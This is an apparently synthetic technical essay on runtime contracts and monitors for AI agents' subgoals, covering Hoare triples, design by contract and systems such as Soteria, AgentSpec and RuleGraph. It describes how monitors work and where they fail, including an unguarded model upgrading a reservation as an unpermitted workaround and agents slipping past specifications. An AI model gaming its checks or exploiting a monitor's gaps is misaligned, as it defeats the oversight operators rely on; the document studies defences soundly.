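# Runtime contracts on agent subgoals and the limits of specifying them

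## Contracts, assertions and agent subgoals

A runtime contract is a set of conditions that a program tests while a piece of work is going on. Some must hold before the work starts, others when it ends. Programmers have written such conditions into ordinary software for decades, mostly to catch bugs. More recently, several researchers have proposed doing the same for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling other software. For example, Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, attaches a contract to every call to the model. An agent usually breaks its task into intermediate aims, or subgoals, and the hope is that a checker could test each one and stop those that would do harm. Whether that can work depends a good deal on how contracts behave in ordinary programs, where people have much more experience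 with them.

### Hoare triples

The basic unit is the assertion, a true-or-false test at a particular point in a program. "The balance is not negative" would be one. Alan Turing recommended assertions in a talk in 1949, as a way for one person to check another's program piece by piece. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, supplied a logic for them. Its central notation, in the form most people use today, is the Hoare triple:

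{P} C {Q}

Here C is a program, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The triple means: if P is true before C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true when it finishes. (Hoare's own version was P {Q} R, with the program in the middle, so the letters in older papers can confuse.)

One of Hoare's examples is a program that divides x by y, both nonnegative whole numbers, by repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 17 and y = 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7, 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2, 3. The postcondition is that r is less than y and that x = r + y × q. It holds here, since 2 is less than 5 and 17 = 2 + 5 × 3.

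Hoare proves that it holds for all numbers, without running the program, by using the equation x = r + y × q. The equation is true before the loop begins, because r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds y to y × q, so the equation stays true. A condition that remains true after every pass is called an invariant. The loop can stop only when r is less than y, so both halves of the postcondition hold when it ends.

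If y is 0, subtracting it never makes r smaller, so the loop runs forever. The triple is still true, because it applies only if the program finishes. Hoare said explicitly that his rules give no basis for proving that a program ends.

For work that proceeds in steps, the important rule is the rule of composition. If {P} C1 {R} and {R} C2 {Q} are both true, then so is {P} C1; C2 {Q}, where the semicolon means "and then". C1 establishes the condition R, and C2 relies on it. The condition C1 establishes can differ from the one C2 needs, as long as the first logically implies the second.

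### Design by contract

Bertrand Meyer made this logic into a way of organising programs. He introduced the term "design by contract" in 1986, in connection with his programming language Eiffel. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains it with the example of a courier. A client who wants a parcel delivered quickly across Paris must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. One party's obligation is generally the other's benefit. The weight limit, for example, means the courier doesn't have to carry anything heavier than 5 kg.

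In software, the supplier is a routine, meaning a named piece of program that does one job, and the client is whatever code calls it. Meyer gives the example of a routine that adds a child to a node in a tree. Its precondition, written after the Eiffel keyword `require`, is that the new node exists. Its postcondition, written after `ensure`, is that the new node has the current node as its parent and that the current node has one more child than before. The keyword `old` refers to a value as it was when the routine started, so a postcondition can compare two states. If the programmer writes no postcondition, Eiffel treats the postcondition as "true", which every state satisfies.

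The contract also determines who is at fault when a check fails. A failed precondition is a bug in the client, which called the routine without meeting its requirements. A failed postcondition is a bug in the supplier, because the precondition held and the routine still did not produce the required result. If the precondition is false, the supplier has no obligations, so the client is at fault even if the routine returns nonsense.

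Meyer concluded from this that a routine should never test its own precondition a second time in its body, since under design by contract each condition belongs to exactly one party. Textbooks of the time instead taught "defensive programming", in which every part of a program checks everything, just in case. These extra checks add code, and with it more places for bugs. Often the client needn't test the precondition either. If one step's postcondition implies the next step's precondition, the client can call one after the other without a check, which is Hoare's rule of composition again.

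That reasoning is safe in a program that does one thing at a time, but less safe when several processes share data. In Meyer's example, a client checks that a queue is not full, but another client fills it before the first can insert an item. Meyer thought preconditions might need a different meaning in such settings and left the matter to further research.

Some conditions apply to a whole class rather than a single routine. In a binary tree, each child of a node must have that node as its parent. Meyer calls this a class invariant. It must be true once the program has created the object and after every routine that outside code can call, though it may be briefly false while a routine runs. He compares invariants to the laws and business customs that apply to every commercial contract even when the contract doesn't state them. The comparison is imperfect because a program tests an invariant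 only if somebody wrote it down.

Meyer's rule for subcontracting is that a routine standing in for another may require less than the original or deliver more, but may not require more or deliver less, because the client has seen only the original terms. The rule would apply naturally to an agent that switches approaches partway through a task.

### Checking one run, proving all of them

A programmer can prove that a program keeps its contract, as Hoare did for the division program, or check the contract while the program runs. Eiffel lets the programmer choose no run-time checks, preconditions only (the default), preconditions and postconditions, those plus class invariants, or every assertion in the program text. A failed check raises an exception, which interrupts normal execution and passes control to the code that handles errors.

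A run-time check covers only the run in which it executes. If the division program passes with 17 and 5, it works for that pair, while the proof covers every pair on which the program finishes. In 1969 Hoare was rather scornful of programmers who try out a fair variety of cases and then believe the program will always work. Forty years later, in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) called it his "basic mistake" to have set proof up in opposition to testing. On joining Microsoft, he had been surprised to find assertions all over the company's code, where developers used them to locate errors during overnight tests rather than to prove anything.

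Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, distinguish run-time verification from model checking. Model checking is an automatic method of proving properties of a system by examining all possible executions of a model of it. Run-time verification examines one execution as the real system produces it. It needs no model and is often computationally easier. A program called a monitor reads a trace, the record of the execution so far, and returns a verdict.

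A monitor sometimes has to return "inconclusive" because the trace is still growing. Take a rule that nothing may delete a file until a backup has finished. The run breaks the rule if a deletion happens first, and satisfies it permanently if the backup finishes first. Until one of these happens, neither verdict is justified, and Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor limited to "true" and "false" would mislead.

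They recommend run-time checking for code that comes as a black box, for information that exists only once the program is running, and for systems whose behaviour depends heavily on surroundings that nobody can describe precisely. An AI agent fits all of these descriptions. Proving something about a single database command may be quite feasible, because the command is short and has a known meaning. But there is no model of the language model from which to list the commands it might issue. A checker for agents will therefore mostly have to judge runs one at a time, and a pass means only that this run satisfied the conditions checked.

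### From a task to tool calls

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, works. Codex combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and some facts about the computer, and sends all of this to the language model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. If it returns a tool call, Codex carries it out, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. This may happen hundreds of times before the model returns a message, which ends the turn.

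The tool calls in this loop are explicit, but the aims behind them may not be. Codex has a tool named `update_plan` that lets the model write and revise a plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar to-do list, where the model adds items, marks them as in progress or completed, and deletes any that turn out to be unnecessary. But according to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, only Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models get the list by default. Newer models keep track of multi-step work without writing it down, unless the operator turns the list on. A subgoal may therefore be an entry in a list, a sentence somewhere in the model's output, or not recorded anywhere an outside program can read. Long sessions can make subgoals even harder to read, because Codex replaces text that grows past a limit with a shorter, partly encrypted version, and an early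 subgoal may survive only in the encrypted part.

When goals are written down, they are typically in ordinary language. A Codex user can set a goal for a long run, and OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the goal text is both the starting prompt and the criterion for completion. Elsewhere in its documentation, OpenAI tells users, "The important part is the contract," meaning that Codex should have a definition of "done" before it starts.

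Codex can also set goals for itself through a tool call, and *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends that everyone use it this way. The firm's engineers found that goals work best as specific success criteria rather than instructions. In one example, the goal was to turn known vulnerabilities into search rules that each flagged the vulnerable version of the code but not the patched one. This is a good postcondition because a program can test it, and it excludes both a rule that finds nothing and a rule that flags everything. A subgoal like "tidy up the old records" is much harder to specify.

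Unlike any of these, a procedure in a program is written in advance in a language with an exact meaning. The program may call it a million times, so spending an afternoon on its contract is probably worthwhile. Meyer's case for contracts relies on this kind of reuse. The checks also have an obvious place, at the routine's entry and exit.

An agent, by contrast, generates a subgoal as it works and may use it only once. Nobody can write a contract for that specific subgoal in advance, so either someone has already prepared conditions general enough to cover it, or a person or machine has to write them when it appears. Even the point at which a subgoal ends can be unclear, since in Claude Code's list an item is complete when the model marks it complete.

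Meyer's division of responsibility also needs some adjusting. The agent that sets a subgoal is the client, but it is also the supplier that carries it out, with a database or a shell as a further supplier underneath. Keeping the roles apart still helps, because a failed precondition points to a mistake in the plan and a failed postcondition to a mistake in the execution. Meyer could do without redundant checks because he assumed that the parties try to keep their side of the contract. A checker meant to guard against the agent can't be built on that assumption, so it will end up closer to the defensive style he argued against.

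### Making room in a customer database

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space in its customer database. The live table, which staff and customers use every day, holds 10,000 records. The agent runs a query and finds that 1,200 of them are more than seven years old. It sets itself two subgoals: copy the old records to an archive, then delete them from the live table. If all goes as the company wants, the archive will hold those 1,200 records and the live table the other 8,800.

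A first contract for the deletion might be:

- Precondition: the archive job has finished.
- Postcondition: no live record is older than seven years.

As a Hoare triple, this is {the archive job has finished} delete the old records {no live record is older than seven years}. Both conditions are easy to test. For the precondition, the checker reads the job's status. For the postcondition, it counts the live records older than seven years. The count should be 1,200 before the deletion and 0 after.

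If the agent tries to delete while the copying is still under way, the precondition is false. The mistake is in the plan, and the deletion should not start. If the job has finished and the deletion runs, but the count afterwards is 40, the mistake is in the deletion. Perhaps the command stopped partway, or the agent worked out the wrong cutoff date. The rule of composition also applies to the two subgoals. If the copying has the postcondition "the archive job has finished", it meets the deletion's precondition, and the whole plan then has the postcondition that no live record is older than seven years.

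Decades of practice with contracts raise three questions about an arrangement like this. The first is how much work it takes to write the conditions. Two lines were enough here, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a turn, and Hoare warned in 2009 that verification only works against errors that someone has specified as carefully as the rest of the program. He expected that at some point an engineer will decide that further specification isn't worth the effort. The second question is what the written conditions leave out, since verification doesn't protect against errors in the specification itself. The third is how much checking slows the program. Microsoft's developers removed the slower assertions before the code went to customers, but an agent's operator can't do this so easily, because the live run is the one that needs checking.

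## How proposed systems check a subgoal

A contract for the database deletion states what to test but not when, and the proposals differ mainly in their timing. A checker can run when the agent states a subgoal, when a plan for the subgoal exists, before each action, or when the agent reports the subgoal done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) similarly sorts the 38 studies it surveys into checks before, during and after execution.

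A later check has more evidence to use but can prevent less harm. When the agent has only stated the subgoal "delete the old records", the system can examine little more than that sentence and the current state of the database. Once the agent reports that it has finished, the system can examine the result, but 1,200 records may already be missing.

### When the agent states the subgoal

Here the checker receives a goal and some description of the current situation. It returns an acceptance, a refusal or a revised goal.

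The idea is older than language models. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how an agent should resolve a conflict between its goals and the need to avoid harm. Their planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, also accepted two kinds of constraint. A `dont-disturb` constraint names a condition that the plan must not make false. A `restore` constraint names a condition that the plan may make false temporarily but should make true again by the end.

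In the database example, a `dont-disturb` constraint might be "every customer record is in the live table or the archive". Deleting a record that has no copy would violate this, but the planner can remove the threat by adding a step that copies the record first. A `restore` constraint would suit a condition like "staff can edit the live table" if the agent has to lock the table while it works.

The constraints also differ in rank. A `dont-disturb` constraint overrides the goal, so the planner abandons the goal if every available plan would violate the constraint. A `restore` constraint doesn't override the goal, so the planner restores what it can but still pursues the goal if some things can't be restored.

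These constraints come with the goal, but the planner can only test them against specific actions. The goal "free up space" disturbs nothing by itself, but a particular deletion might. Classical planners can predict this because every action comes with an exact description of its effects, but a shell command that a language model has just written has no such description.

One way around this is to judge the state that the goal would bring about, rather than the actions. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban et al., 2026) describes a system called RuleGraph that does this. A language model first turns six general principles, such as never physically harming anyone, into rules about the objects in the robot's surroundings. The system then splits the user's instruction into parts, labels each part legitimate or illegitimate in the context of the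 whole, and builds a goal from only the legitimate parts.

The goal safety check comes next, before any planning. A language model uses the instruction, the labelled parts, the relevant rules and a symbolic description of the world to judge whether the state implied by the goal would preserve or recreate a harmful outcome. If it would, the robot refuses.

In one example, a user asks the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and to leave the oven running with its door open. RuleGraph removes the oven request and keeps the harmless goal of putting the mitt on the counter. In another, RuleGraph refuses an instruction to move a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet to a shelf, which the user presents as part of a routine audit. Picking up a small object and putting it on a shelf are both harmless actions, and the danger is visible only in the resulting state, where the detector no longer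 works.

RuleGraph handled 81 of 97 instructions correctly and let no attacks through. Most of the instructions mixed legitimate requests with one attack. SafePlan, the best of the earlier systems compared, handled 19 correctly and let 5 attacks through. RuleGraph also completed 40 out of 40 purely harmless instructions, so it wasn't just refusing everything.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the goal check, because RuleGraph also checks the plans, and Taheri and colleagues did not test the goal check alone. When they replaced the elaborate planning stage with a simpler one and kept everything else, 2 of the 97 attacks succeeded, so at least two harmful instructions can get past the goal check. A check on states will also miss harm that depends on the method. For example, "No live record is older than seven years" describes an acceptable database even if nobody copied the old records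 before removing them.

### When a plan for the subgoal exists

At this point the checker receives the intended steps, and it can return specific faults before anything has happened in the world.

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple version, a planner for household robots. A language model divides a task into two to five subgoals and writes steps for each. A program with about 250 lines of hand-written rules then goes through the steps and tracks where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and what is open or switched on. For example, the robot must have found an object and have empty hands before picking it up, and it must have opened a container before putting something inside. If a step breaks a rule, the program returns the reason and the model rewrites the steps for that subgoal. In a simulator, 71% of SAGE's steps succeeded, compared with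 60% for simpler planners.

Bui and colleagues call this a safety monitor, but the rules concern whether the robot can perform a step, not whether it should. The rules would allow a plan to find a phone, open the microwave, put the phone inside, close the door and switch the microwave on.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents Soteria, a system that also checks whether a plan breaks an organisation's policies. It starts from a contract for each tool, much like Meyer's contracts for routines. For instance, the contract for a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number.

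Tool contracts cover one call at a time, so Soteria adds policy specifications, which constrain the order of calls and the data that passes between them. One airline policy is that, before cancelling a reservation, the agent must check that the customer hasn't already flown part of it. As a formula, this is roughly:

∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

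For every call c that cancels a reservation, there must be a call c′ to the flown-status tool that came earlier (≺), concerned the same reservation, and returned "true", meaning no flight had been flown. Another kind of specification requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't invent it. A language model drafts the contracts and specifications from the policy documents, and people then correct them, which took a few hours per set of test tasks.

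Soteria also has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures, each with its own contract. The cancellation sub-plan requires a valid reservation number and guarantees that the reservation will be either cancelled or, if the policy doesn't permit that, left unchanged. When a customer writes "cancel my reservation and refund me", the model only has to write a short parent plan that calls the cancellation sub-plan and then the refund sub-plan. The verifier treats each sub-plan like a tool. Following Hoare's rule of composition, it checks the precondition at the call and assumes the postcondition afterwards, without examining the sub-plan's steps.

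These sub-plans are probably the closest thing in any of the proposals to subgoals with contracts. But they are defined in advance, for procedures the policy already describes, so an agent that invents a new subgoal halfway through a task has no ready-made contract for it.

A plan in Soteria is a guarded transition system. This is a graph in which the nodes are stages of the work and the edges are tool calls or calls to sub-plans. An edge may have a guard, a true-or-false condition on the data collected so far, and the plan can follow the edge only if the guard is true. He and colleagues illustrate this with a plan for cancelling a reservation:

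1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.

The plan looks reasonable, and it correctly applies a real rule about recent bookings. However, it skips the flown-status check.

To find such errors, Soteria translates the plan into verification conditions, logical statements that must all be true if the plan is correct, and sends them to Dafny, an automatic program verifier. For each stage s there is a formula Σ(s) that describes everything that could be true when the plan gets there. Each tool call adds that tool's postcondition to the formula, and each branch adds its guard. Dafny then checks three properties:

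- **Tool contracts:** Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P. If the plan is at stage s and the guard g is true, then the precondition P of the next tool must be true as well.
- **Progress:** The plan can reach every stage, and at every stage at least one guard is true. "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover all cases, so the cancellation plan can't get stuck at that point.
- **Policy:** The verifier keeps a log of the calls that each path through the plan would make, with their order, arguments and results. Every policy specification must hold for the log at the end of every path.

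The cancellation plan violates the policy. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains one call to the cancellation tool and none to the flown-status tool. The formula requires a flown-status call before the cancellation call, so it is false, and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool.

This is a proof in Hoare's sense, because it covers every reservation the plan might handle. It is feasible because the plan is a short program in a restricted language. Soteria rejects any plan that contains a loop, for example, so Hoare's problem of programs that never finish doesn't arise. The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe.

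When a plan fails, Soteria sends the model a message identifying the specification that failed, and the model can revise the plan up to eight times. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, 65 of 68 plans eventually passed, compared with 38 of 60 without the library of sub-plans.

If no version passes, Soteria proceeds with the best partly verified plan and relies on a second check during execution. It needs this check even when a plan passes, because in its usual mode the plan is only guidance and the model may call other tools. A program called SpecMonitor intercepts each proposed call, adds it to the trace so far, and blocks it if the longer trace would violate a specification.

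### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 customer requests to an airline, 114 requests to an online shop, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs involving files, documents and command lines. They compared Soteria with an agent that had no guardrail and with three existing systems, NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each action. The other two are explained in the next part of this section.

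The table gives the safe success rate, which is Dantas and colleagues' term for the percentage of tasks that the agent completed correctly without violating any written specification. The number in brackets is the rate for the best of the four alternatives.

| Model | Airline | Online shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 (50.0) | 35.1 (20.2) | 11.6 (2.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 (36.0) | 45.6 (38.6) | 16.3 (2.3) |
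| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 (30.0) | 56.1 (31.6) | 9.3 (4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 (56.0) | 90.4 (46.5) | 18.6 (11.6) |

Soteria's conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent violated no written specification, was 100% for every model on every benchmark. Conformance for the alternatives ranged from 41.9% to 93.0%.

The 100% conformance is not very surprising, because runs are scored against the same specifications that SpecMonitor enforces. A violation could hardly appear unless the monitor malfunctioned. He and colleagues also corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results. Full conformance is good evidence that the monitor works as designed, but it doesn't measure harm that the specifications leave out.

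In one example from He and colleagues, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and GPT-5.4-mini, running without a guardrail, upgraded one of them to business class before cancelling both. Business reservations are eligible for cancellation. The paper describes the upgrade as an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit, yet none of its 24 airline specifications seems to forbid it. The relevant one requires only that some earlier lookup showed a business cabin. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, made the flown-status check and then cancelled could count as fully conformant.

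The success rates are more informative because a task counts as a success only if the final outcome is also right. Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the shop tasks even when violations are ignored, so Soteria's 90.4% is a large and real improvement. The unguarded model often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human without making the change. A plan that named the change seems to have fixed this.

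On Toolathlon, unguarded Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, while Opus with Soteria completed 8. Soteria comes out ahead only because 8 of the 13 unguarded runs violated a specification. The specifications include a rule that the agent must read back every file after writing it, which is good practice, but skipping it is not obviously unsafe.

Another result suggests that verifying the plan does little for conformance by itself, since a proof about a plan doesn't help much when the agent departs from it. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini with an unverified plan had 74% conformance. Verification raised this to 80%, adding sub-plans left it unchanged, and only SpecMonitor raised it to 100%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 54%, 56%, 58% and 100%.

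The success rates in the table come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% (95% confidence interval 46.3% to 55.3%), and AgentSpec's was 48.0% (45.5% to 50.5%). The intervals overlap, and Soteria's lead is less than three points, compared with ten in the table. Soteria might have done better with all eight retries. AgentSpec, which doesn't verify plans, completed almost as many tasks safely with this model, though its conformance was lower, at 91.2%.

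### Before each action

A check that runs before an action receives the specific tool call, its arguments, and the trace so far. The simplest outputs are "allow" and "block", though some systems can also ask the user.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, one or more predicates and a response. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, and both the user's son and a new colleague are called Bob. A rule can have the transfer tool as its trigger, "the recipient is not a family member" as its predicate, and "ask the user" as its response. Transfers to the son then go through without interruption.

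The precondition from the database example could become a rule like this:

```
rule @delete_after_archiving
trigger delete_records
check !archive_job_finished
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". An AgentSpec predicate describes the situation that the rule should catch, so the precondition is negated. A rule with several predicates applies only when all of them are true.

Each predicate runs a small function, typically in Python, that reads the user's request and the trace and returns true or false. Some are quite crude. One looks for file-deletion commands in the code the agent is about to run, and another checks whether a program fetches a page from outside a list of trusted addresses. AgentSpec can also apply rules after an action has changed the state, or when the agent is about to finish. A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, run a fixed action, or have the model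 reconsider.

In one test, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with one hand-written rule for each category. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. Of the 89 unflagged attempts, 58 were in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the flaw in question, so they were not real misses. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of the 333 proceed as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. For example, some harmless scripts unpacked stored data with a method that is dangerous when the data comes from an untrusted source, but here the data was part of the script.

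With a simulated household robot, the rules cut the completion rate for hazardous instructions to zero in all ten categories, while the rate for safe instructions fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule covered 96 of the hazardous cases by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. However, the researchers wrote the rules for the kinds of risk in the tests, so the tests didn't measure how the rules would handle a kind of risk that nobody had listed.

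*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) stays closer to Meyer's vocabulary but applies it to a whole session with an agent. The monitor tests preconditions once, on the initial state, and invariants on every state. It also tests every action against "governance constraints", such as a spending limit or a ban on a certain tool. Invariants and governance constraints can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but the agent may violate a soft one, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers within a set number of steps.

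Since a language model may behave differently each time it runs, these contracts include a probability p. An agent satisfies the hard constraints if, with probability at least p, all of them hold at every step of the session. This becomes more demanding as sessions get longer. If an agent complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps, its probability of completing 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

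A contract of this kind has no separate postcondition, because Bhardwaj defines an agent's postcondition as whatever its invariants guarantee when it stops. The format is therefore better at expressing what an agent must preserve along the way than what it must deliver, which is awkward for subgoals because they are usually meant to change something. A hard invariant can require that every record be in the live table or the archive throughout the deletion. It can't require that no live record be older than seven years, since that is false when the deletion starts and should be true when it ends.

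Bhardwaj reports that across 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents with these contracts complied with 88% to 100% of the hard constraints and detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. The second finding is weak evidence for the method, since an agent without a contract has no way to detect a violation. In Soteria's comparison, conformance ranged from 52.0% to 93.0% with Agent Behavioral Contracts, similar to the 46.5% to 93.0% with AgentSpec. Some of AgentSpec's shortfall may come from translation, because He and colleagues had to convert their specifications into its rule format.

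### When the agent reports the subgoal done

The checker can now compare the actual result with what the subgoal was supposed to produce. It returns a pass or a failure, ideally with a reason.

Claude Code lets the model mark its own to-do items as complete. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra et al., 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that instead requires each subtask to pass tests written before the work begins. The planner, a strong model, divides the task into subtasks, identifies the dependencies between them, specifies the name and format of every output, and writes the tests. A cheaper model then carries out each subtask. It receives the instructions and inputs for that subtask but not the overall task.

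Some of the tests are Python assertions about the type, format or value of an output. Others are plain-language criteria that a language model applies. A subtask must pass every test. If it fails, the cheaper model tries again with the error messages, and after repeated failures the planner writes a new plan.

The mix of tests depends heavily on the task. On a hard set of programming problems, VeriMAP ran about 14 Python tests and 2 ordinary-language tests per problem. On questions whose answers were spread over several news articles, it ran about 7 ordinary-language tests and hardly any in Python.

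Xu and colleagues tested whether specific tests help by comparing VeriMAP with a version in which a general-purpose verifier judges each output against the subtask's instructions. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, specific tests raised accuracy from 28.4% to 40.5% on the hard programming problems and from 29.0% to 41.2% on olympiad mathematics. GPT-4.1 working alone reached 36.5% and 40.8%, so VeriMAP beat it by 4 percentage points on the programming problems but only 0.4 on mathematics.

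On the news questions, specific tests made almost no difference with GPT-4.1 as the planner. With two other planners, they lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 55.8% and from 79.0% to 64.6%. Tests are presumably easier to write in advance for code than for an answer that is still unknown.

VeriMAP comes closest of these systems to writing a postcondition for a subgoal when the subgoal appears. But its tests are meant to ensure correct answers, not safety, and they check only the output that the cheaper model returns. In the database example, such a test could confirm that the agent returned a well-formed report of 1,200 archived records, but confirming that the archive holds them would require querying the archive.

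Soteria also makes some checks at this stage. After each tool call, SpecMonitor checks the result against the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if the result doesn't satisfy it, because the proof of the plan assumed that postcondition. When the task ends, SpecMonitor checks for outstanding obligations, such as a file that the agent wrote and never read back.

The table below sets out who writes the predicates in each system, what they read and when they run.

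| System | Who writes the predicate | What it reads | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner of Weld and Etzioni | People, in advance | The described effects of each action | While the planner builds a plan |
| Goal check of Taheri and colleagues | A language model, from six fixed principles | The instruction, its labelled parts, the goal and a description of the world | Before planning |
| SAGE | People, in about 250 lines of rules | The planned steps and a simple record of the robot's state | After planning each subgoal |
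| Soteria, plan verification | A language model drafts, people correct | Every path through the plan | After planning, before any tool call |
| Soteria, SpecMonitor | The same | The proposed call, its result and the trace so far | Before and after each call, and at the end of the task |
| AgentSpec | People, or a language model | The user's request, the trace and the proposed action | Before an action, after a change of state, or at the finish |
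| Agent Behavioral Contracts | People, in advance | The observed state and the proposed action | At the start of a session and at every step |
| VeriMAP | The planning model, for each subtask | The output of the subtask | After each subtask |

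## What a monitor can observe and enforce

A check that runs while an agent works can use only the trace so far, so it cannot enforce some rules, however well written they are. Rule writers usually care about what happened to the customer or the database, but the trace records tool calls and their results.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of requirement on a program's run. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. In the database example, "the agent never deletes a record that has no copy in the archive" is a safety property, and "the agent eventually archives every old record" is a liveness property.

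Both terms have exact definitions. Let α be a finite trace and β a possible continuation, so that αβ is the whole run.

- P is a **safety property** if every run that violates P begins with some finite α such that αβ violates P for every β.
- P is a **liveness property** if every finite α has at least one β such that αβ satisfies P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. If a rule forbids deleting uncopied records, an agent breaks it as soon as it deletes one, whatever happens next. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. No finite trace can violate it, because the required event could still happen later.

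"Safety" in this sense has little to do with harm. First come, first served is a safety property because serving somebody out of turn is an identifiable event that nobody can undo. Conversely, an agent that locks a database table and never unlocks it could do a lot of damage while violating only a liveness property.

A Hoare triple is a safety property because it forbids a program that starts with the precondition true from finishing with the postcondition false. Termination is a liveness property, which Hoare's rules left out. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the backup eventually finishes, and the agent deletes nothing until then" combines a ban on early deletion with a requirement that the backup finish.

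### Monitors that can only stop the program

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only stop the program when it is about to break a rule. The answer is safety properties and nothing else, for three reasons:

- The monitor sees one run, so each run must satisfy or violate the rule by itself, regardless of what other runs might have looked like.
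- The monitor can't see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. If the trace so far violates the rule, the monitor has to reject it, even if a later step would have put things right.
- The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that meets all three conditions fits the definition of a safety property.

The first condition excludes some rules that operators of agents want, such as a rule that a confidential file must not influence an agent's emails. Checking this rule requires knowing what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and no single run contains that information. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading the file", but this also blocks harmless emails. Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, though it may stop runs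 that the original would have allowed, and in the extreme case it forbids everything.

Schneider's example of a liveness requirement is that a customer who pays for a service must receive it. A monitor can ensure that, after the payment, the seller does nothing except provide the service. It can't ensure that the seller provides it, because the seller can stop acting. An agent that takes a payment and then ends the session would get past such a monitor.

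Even some safety properties can't be enforced. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the database" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit. This suggests that adding a deadline counted in steps can make a liveness requirement enforceable. For example, "Answer every refund request within ten tool calls" is a safety property. But if the agent has made ten calls without answering, the monitor can only stop it before the eleventh, which satisfies the rule but leaves the customer without an answer.

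Most of the systems for agents return a message when they block an action, so the model can try something else. This may well help the agent finish its task, but according to Schneider, notifying the program doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

### Monitors that can hold actions back

A more powerful monitor could suppress an action, or insert one the program never requested. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that this enlarges the set of enforceable rules. They require the monitor to be sound, meaning what it lets through always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it doesn't change the effect of runs that already obey the rule.

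Their monitor reports to the program that an action has been carried out while holding the action back. Once the whole sequence satisfies the rule, the monitor performs all the actions it was holding. Database transactions are similar in that a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

A rule might require an agent that does anything to eventually write an entry in an audit log. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce it. A more powerful monitor can enforce it by holding every action until the agent writes the entry, then releasing them all. If the agent never writes the entry, no action takes effect, and a run with no actions obeys the rule.

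Ligatti and colleagues call the rules this method can handle "infinite renewal properties". An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings satisfy it. Every safety property qualifies, and so do some liveness properties. The rule "the agent eventually closes every file it opens" does not qualify. Suppose the agent opens file 1, then file 2, closes file 1, opens file 3, closes file 2, and continues in this pattern forever. It eventually closes every file, but at least one file is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the actions.

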